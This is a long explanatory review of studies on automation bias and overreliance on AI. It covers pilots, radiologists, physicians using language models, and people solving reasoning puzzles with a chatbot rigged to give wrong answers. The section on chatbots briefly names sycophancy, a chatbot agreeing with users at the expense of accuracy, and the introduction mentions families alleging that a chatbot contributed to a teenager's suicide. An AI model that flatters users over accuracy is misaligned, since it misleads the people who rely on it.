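# Overreliance on AI and uncritical user trust, including cases of serious harm to teenagers

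## What overreliance on AI means and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting the output of an AI system when that output is wrong. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), who reviewed about 60 papers for Microsoft in *Overreliance on AI*, explain that this matters for safety because policymakers want humans to oversee AI. Users are then the last safeguard against its failures, and that safeguard fails when they accept wrong output. Doctors, lawyers and police officers have acted on AI output they could have checked. Teenagers have turned to chatbots for company and guidance, and some families allege that a chatbot contributed to a child's death by suicide.

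Psychologists studied overreliance on machines long before chatbots. They called it automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. The main concepts used to describe overreliance on AI come from that work.

### Errors of commission and omission

Research on overreliance began in aviation. Human error caused many air accidents, so the industry automated tasks such as navigation and fault detection, and psychologists wanted to know what new errors this would introduce. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made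 the same mistake.

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots of computerised cockpits, defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong prompt without checking it or despite other evidence, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty made an error of omission. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reports that the ship's navigation system malfunctioned and nobody intervened while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

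In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students sat at a simulated flight display, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

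Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. An aid can therefore raise the total score while causing a serious bias that the total doesn't reveal.

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" on every instruction, and telling students during training that they must check all made no difference to either kind of error. Students who were told about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omissions did not decrease.

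### Trust and reliance

People also err in the other direction. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper whose terms later researchers adopted, called overreliance "misuse" of automation and its neglect "disuse", which commonly follows a run of false alarms. (They kept "abuse" for designers and managers who automate a task with no regard for the people left working alongside the machine.)

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that the system is dependable. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the system's output. They accept that misuse comes partly from too much trust and disuse partly from too little, but trust doesn't fully determine reliance. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may doubt a system but have nothing else to use. In Skitka's study, students estimated on average that the aid's instructions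 were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they obeyed two thirds of its wrong instructions. A questionnaire about trust would have given little warning that they would rely on the aid too much.

Definitions of reliance apply case by case. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that appropriate reliance requires a person to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is only complying, even though they will score well.

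### Counting right and wrong acceptances

In the usual experiment, people judge a series of cases with known answers, such as loan applications or pictures of aircraft, and see an AI's advice on each. Some of the advice is wrong, and participants aren't told which. The researchers separately count how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

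A simpler measure would be the share of cases in which the person ends up agreeing with the AI. An invented example shows its flaw. Suppose there are 100 cases with two possible answers each, and the AI is right in 80. A person working alone is right in 70, with the same error rate whether the AI is right or wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, they follow it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 70% of the cases where it is wrong.

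| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person correct, working alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Person correct, with advice | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Person matches the AI, working alone | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Person matches the AI, with advice | 72 | 14 | 86 |

With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so the person now scores 72 + 6 = 78. That is better than the 70 they would score alone, but worse than the 80 they would have scored by copying the AI every time, because they rejected eight right answers and only six wrong ones. A person with advice outscores the AI only if they reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. This person is also heavily overreliant, since they accepted 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, and without help they would have gotten 14 of those 20 cases right.

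The agreement rate of 86% shows none of this. Someone who accepted all 80 right answers and 6 wrong ones would have the same rate and score 94, while someone who accepted all 20 wrong answers and 66 right ones would score 66. Agreement also does not show that the advice had any influence, since the person in the example would have matched the AI in 62 cases without seeing its answers. Counting how often people switch their answers after seeing the advice has a similar flaw, because a switch can make an answer right or wrong.

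This is why the answer people give before seeing the advice is useful. Of the 14 wrong answers the person accepted, they would have given 6 anyway, so the advice caused only the other 8 errors. Traditional scoring counts all 14 as overreliance. A method from 2023 considers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. It measures how often the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. In the example, these rates are 16 out of 24 and 6 out of 14, provided the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. Raees and Papangelis found each method in ten of their 22 studies, so two papers that both report on "reliance" may have measured different things.

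Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake, and seven used a simulated AI. The experiments are good evidence that overreliance exists and of what makes it stronger or weaker, but they do not show how often trained professionals accept wrong advice on an ordinary working day.

### Why people accept wrong advice

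People overrely partly because checking takes effort. Skitka tested this in three further studies by showing people a computer's recommendation next to a gauge reading and telling them how reliable each was. The preference for the computer disappeared, and when both sources called for action, people went with the more reliable one. So the students at the flight display had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than considered the readings and dismissed them. The stakes also matter. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort, as with an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

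Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that higher accuracy can make automation bias more likely, because people stop examining the output of a system that is nearly always right. They also describe evidence that people transfer trust from one AI system to another, but rarely from one human colleague to another. AI's reputation alone can be enough to make people follow its advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game in which participants studied a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who had concluded that the partner would very probably not cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate labelled "AI". Labelling the advice as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

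The wording of AI output can also affect reliance. The position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that the fluent and potentially persuasive text of language models heightens automation bias and the tendency to treat a program as a person. Romeo and Conti add that longer explanations tend to seem more plausible, and that advice with no sign of uncertainty may be especially persuasive to less expert users.

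People may also feel that the machine has taken over the job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt they could offload responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. That is only a correlation. In a hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, stressing participants' responsibility did not make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but telling them that the AI could make mistakes did.

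These explanations fit different kinds of behaviour. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people never consult the contrary evidence available to them, and strong automation bias when they attend to that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Saved effort explains the weak form well. The strong form looks more like misplaced trust, though one can object that it isn't a bias at all, because a person who is unsure of their own answer may be quite rational to defer to a system with a better record. The invented example gives this objection some support, since that person would have done best by copying the AI every time. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the case of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but still defers to it about a gig worker. The officer had a specific reason to doubt the system, however unsure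 they felt. The reply is convincing when such a reason exists, but without one, a person can follow a sensible policy of deferring and still accept some of the system's errors.

Romeo and Conti's main conclusion from 35 experiments with 19,774 participants is that trust explains only part of people's overreliance on AI. In one of the studies, trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI. People overrelied more when the AI's output was hard to check or their workload was heavy, and somewhat less when they had expertise in the subject. Those who met a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. In an aircraft-identification study with 9,000 participants, those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge overrelied most, and those with the most knowledge struck the best balance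 between accepting and rejecting it.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants accepted advice that suited what they already believed and resisted the rest. Alberdi et al. (2009) had warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about causes, and so lead them to favour training and new procedures even where these do not address the cause. The word is safest when used only to mean that someone accepted something wrong, without implying why.

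### What chatbots changed

Pilots are highly trained and cockpit aids do a limited job, but drivers use automated features without comparable training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe how drivers acquire these features when they buy a newer car or when a software update arrives with some written notes. Drivers need no exam or certificate to use them, and learn what the system can do by using it on the road.

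Anyone can use a chatbot, without training and usually without supervision, and ask it about any subject. This breadth makes it harder for users to form well-founded trust. Lee and See pointed out that people may trust a system as a whole without distinguishing the functions it performs well from those it performs badly. A chatbot has countless functions to distinguish, all offered through the same text box and in the same confident prose. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns of an "illusion of universal competence" that masks how unevenly the models perform across fields.

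Conversation also let people rely on machines for more things. They may adopt a chatbot's answer instead of reasoning for themselves, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. They may come to depend on the chatbot for comfort or company (emotional reliance). The chatbot may also tend to agree with them at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy).

The standard experiment, which uses a list of cases with one correct answer each, is hard to apply to conversations. A single reply can mix true and false statements, and the user can question it, rephrase the request or copy the text. Some researchers have therefore begun to study what users do during the conversation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) pairs records of people's behaviour while using a chatbot with measurements of their overreliance, and identifies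 five patterns of behaviour that correspond to it. The aim is eventually to detect overreliance as it happens.

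## Doctors who read scans with wrong AI suggestions

Doctors are a harder test of overreliance than the lay people in most experiments. They train for years to make the judgements that AI now advises them on, and their mistakes can injure patients. Researchers have most closely studied radiologists, who interpret scans, because AI tools that mark or classify findings on images came into use before chatbots.

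### The mammogram experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of what looked like an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. These categories help doctors decide what to do next, but they aren't diagnoses. The system suggested a category for each image and could display a heatmap over it.

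The AI was a sham, and the researchers controlled what it suggested. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up its credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists did far worse on the mammograms with wrong suggestions:

| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
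| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch says he expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the very experienced group. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, a mistake that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

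The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The study can't separate the two because the researchers never had the radiologists read without the system, a limitation they acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 80% or so that each group achieved with right suggestions therefore includes whatever help those suggestions gave.

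In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but gives no estimate of the effect in routine screening. A more accurate system would mislead them on fewer patients, but each error might be more likely to mislead them if high accuracy makes people stop checking, as Romeo and Conti suggest.

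Other studies did include the missing comparison. In one that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye-tracking showed readers looking at these cases less often and for less time, which may explain the drop. Like Skitka's students, they made errors of omission. However, the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI errors.

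Experience sometimes protects doctors completely from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The sample is small, but the results follow the same order as those in the mammogram experiment.

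*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, showed trainee radiologists misleading AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they placed in the correct BI-RADS category, the trainees still changed the patient's management plan to follow the AI. This looks like the strong form of automation bias, since they had already judged the image correctly.

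### Language models as advisers

A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences, that tested whether wrong advice of this kind misleads doctors who know its risks. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

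Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given unaltered advice and 73.3% for those given the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, so if the drop came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, it was about twice as large in those cases. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

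Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they did better than untrained physicians would have. They were still prone to error after 20 hours of training.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tried to reproduce the questions and answers of a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all of them difficult cases. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and their list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

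The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own. Without this baseline, they would have attributed those errors to the AI. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 38.8% of unassisted consultations and 55.8% of assisted ones. The 17-point difference suggests overreliance, but it was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. The comparison also somewhat overstates the assistant's benefits, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

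The form of the AI's advice also affects doctors' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step version clearly improved accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points over working alone.

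When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list of five possible diagnoses still gave that diagnosis in 63% of cases where the explanation was sound and 80% where it was not. Those who saw a single diagnosis followed wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning did so 30% of the time. The list seems to have made doctors more likely to settle on an answer too early, which a list of alternatives is meant to prevent.

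Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures give this limited support, since doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the answer alone. Part of the gain may have come from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single answer, and 65% for the first item when it gave a list. The advantage of the step-by-step version remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

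### A hospital where doctors did not seem to copy

None of these experiments affected a patient's care, and in several the researchers deliberately included many errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 real patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before their appointment and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A control group saw the specialist without using PreA. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, and doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Such time pressure might lead doctors to copy the report.

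The researchers had planned to test whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments. If they were, their clinical notes for PreA patients should have differed from their notes for other patients. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two apart, and none of the five parts of the notes, which included diagnosis, tests and treatment, differed significantly. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption.

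The test is good evidence that PreA did not systematically change doctors' decisions, but weaker evidence about overreliance, because it did not isolate the cases where PreA was wrong. In a separate comparison, PreA's diagnoses substantially agreed with the doctors' notes in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining cases had no physician's note to compare. If PreA usually suggests what the doctor would have concluded anyway, a doctor who copies it and a doctor who thinks independently will write much the same notes, except when PreA is wrong. A modest number of copied errors could go undetected among two thousand patients.

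### When the AI is taken away

A doctor may also come to depend on an AI that is right. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen helps doctors find them. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used the AI and 40.4% when they didn't.

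Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland performed when such a system was off. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

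Sánchez, who found no other direct evidence of deskilling in a search of four databases, gives several reasons to doubt that the decline shows deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. The study didn't randomly assign colonoscopies to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. For instance, once a centre has an AI system, the patients whom doctors examine without it may not be typical. Detection rates also vary with the season and drift over time, and each period lasted only three months. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to waiting for the machine to prompt them. In that case their attention might return within days, without the retraining that a lost skill would need, but the study has no later measurements that could distinguish the two explanations.

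The endoscopists in Poland had years of unaided practice before they used AI, but trainees may never acquire the skill. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, call this "never-skilling" and suggest that trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's.

### Whether doctors should simply defer

Deferring to an AI system that is better than the doctor may be rational even though some of its answers are wrong, and recent results strengthen that argument. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which questions to ask and tests to order. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, starting with limited information. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*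 (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whereas the physicians in the study were generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Still, a gap of 47 points on the hard cases gives a generalist little reason to prefer their own first guess.

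A doctor working with AI does not necessarily do better than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those with conventional resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. More generally, where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to be better than people and AI together, according to an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* described by Medical Economics.

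Some arithmetic shows why this can happen. Suppose a system is right in 83 of 100 cases, as Microsoft's was, and a doctor reviews every answer. The doctor is a good reviewer who rejects 12 of the 17 wrong answers and only 8 of the 83 right ones. Each rejected right answer costs a correct diagnosis. A rejected wrong answer gains one only if the doctor can then find the right diagnosis, and on hard cases they may manage that half the time. The result is 83 − 8 + 6 = 81, slightly worse than if the doctor had accepted everything. (The doctor may still have done some good by catching the other six errors, if doubt leads to another test or a second opinion before treatment.)

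In the mammogram experiment, the sham AI was right on 28 of the 40 test images, or 70%. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, inexperienced readers rated about 62% correctly, moderately experienced readers 64% and very experienced readers 71%. The inexperienced and moderately experienced readers would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. They followed many of the wrong suggestions, but they also rejected enough of the right ones to lose more correct ratings than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

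These calculations assume that everyone knows how accurate the system is, so they don't settle how doctors should behave. Hospitals have been badly wrong about accuracy. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Deferring to the model would have been a mistake, but clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not have worked out these rates from their own patients.

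A doctor who always defers to an AI system passes all its errors on to the patient, even if the system is known to be highly accurate. To do better than the system alone, doctors must be able to tell its wrong answers from its right ones and know what to do instead. Doctors who can't tell them apart will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. Goh's trial and Qazi's suggest that doctors often can't when the output is a written diagnosis. In Goh's trial, physicians using GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 could alone, though this may be partly because they asked it the wrong questions. In Qazi's trial, physicians accepted wrong answers that experts had planted.

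Doctors using AI do better at some tasks. Sánchez suggests that this depends on how hard the AI's output is to check. When AI marks a spot on a mammogram or a colonoscopy image, the doctor can look at the spot and decide. To check a proposed diagnosis of a complicated illness, the doctor must do much of the reasoning that the AI was supposed to save. This hypothesis fits the trials. In a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Language models have a more mixed record. Besides the small effect that Goh and colleagues found in diagnosis, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points on cases about managing a patient's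 treatment, but added about two minutes per case.

Specialists can sometimes check a written assessment as well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists used AMIE, Google's medical language model, and reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant fabrications. The cardiologists caught most of these while overseeing AMIE, and together they made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild and concrete, such as a feature of a heart scan that was not in the scan report. A doctor can check such a statement against the record, but a plausible, mistaken judgement about what the findings mean is harder to catch.

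Another option is to tell doctors which answers deserve suspicion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three cases again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The colours showed them which recommendations to check, but they still had to decide what to do about a red light. The method depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as the first, and they had no particular reason to share errors that researchers had planted in ChatGPT's output.

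## People who solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is often wrong

People often accept a chatbot's wrong answers to simple reasoning puzzles, even though anyone can check such an answer in a few seconds. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) showed this in three experiments in which 1,372 participants attempted a total of 9,593 puzzles. The two Wharton School researchers call accepting a chatbot's answer in this way "cognitive surrender". They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

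### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* to measure how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

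Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles of this kind. Some participants had a chat window running ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they could use or ignore. For each puzzle, a hidden prompt made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. On any other subject, it answered normally. Participants then typed their own answer.

In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where its answer was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

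The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer would count as a follower. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference when nobody consulted it, it caused about 27 extra mistakes per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Participants adopted about 80 wrong answers per 100 consultations, so they would probably have made about 53 of those mistakes anyway. The effect is still large, because if they would otherwise have solved 46 puzzles in 100, like the people working alone, they lost more than half of their correct answers.

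Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly reduce it. Some of the increase was justified, because averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, roughly 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, and even people working alone were far too confident.

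### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second study, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. In the third, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. Participants in both studies had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, randomly placed, which measured how well they did alone.

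The follow rates below are shares of the puzzles on which participants opened the chat.

| Study and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Solved without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Study 2, unlimited time | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
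| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

Published summaries often give one figure without saying which study it comes from. For instance, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw says that people adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time". Across all three studies, participants adopted the chatbot's answer on 73.2% of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong.

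Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles, but in the second study it hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers. In the combined data, it had a clearer effect on how often people rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle. They did so in only 6.2% of cases under time pressure, about 12 points less often than without it. A right answer from the chatbot could make up for the lack of time. Under time pressure, participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

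Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, the study can't show which one helped.

Even so, wrong advice was no less harmful with payment and feedback. Without them, people solved 42.4% of puzzles alone and 30.7% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of about 12 percentage points. With them, the figures were 64.2% and 45.5%, a loss of about 19 points. People with payment and feedback rejected more wrong answers, but they also solved more puzzles alone. Each person tried only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the two losses may be due to chance.

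### Who followed the wrong answers

People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its mistakes. In the combined data, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. People who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were better at resisting wrong answers, as were people who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

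In the second study, only trust predicted who followed the chatbot. Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because the chatbot had just seemed helpful. The puzzles also test reasoning, so people with higher fluid intelligence may have resisted wrong answers because they could solve more of the puzzles alone.

### Whether AI is a third system of thought

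Psychologists commonly divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman popularized this division in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI system. In their theory, System 3 can support, discourage or replace deliberate thinking.

They distinguish two ways of using System 3. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a task but keeps control of the judgement, as when an accountant uses a calculator and checks whether the total makes sense. In cognitive surrender, the person also hands over the judgement and adopts the AI's conclusion as their own. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw suggests that people can slip from offloading into surrender. They may find that AI does well at a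 structured task such as coding, and then rely on it for questions where it is much less accurate.

The experiments don't directly measure the difference between surrendering and offloading. Shaw and Nave count people as surrendering if they consult the chatbot and follow its wrong answer, and as offloading if they consult it, reject its wrong answer and give the right one. But someone who thinks hard about the puzzle, reaches 10 cents, and then opens the chat to check can count as surrendering despite having reasoned for themselves. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 students on the original three puzzles and found only a weak link between spending longer and being right. On two of the puzzles, students who gave the tempting wrong answer were not reliably faster than those who answered correctly. Some people who get these puzzles wrong may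 be trying but lack the arithmetic skills.

Older theories can explain most of the results. Automation bias predicts that people will do better when a machine is right and worse when it is wrong, as Skitka's students did decades before ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave cite research showing that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's on structured tasks, but use the algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. The third study fits this pattern, because people followed fewer wrong answers once they received feedback.

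Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias describes particular errors, whereas surrender is a broader tendency to stop deliberating. They also planned the feedback partly to test the rival explanation, that people relied on the chatbot because they thought it accurate. If so, they reasoned, feedback about its mistakes should weaken that reliance. It did, although many people still followed wrong answers. But participants had little opportunity to learn. The chatbot was available on six puzzles and gave wrong answers on half of them, and participants consulted it about half the time, so a typical person would have received only one or two wrong answers in the whole session.

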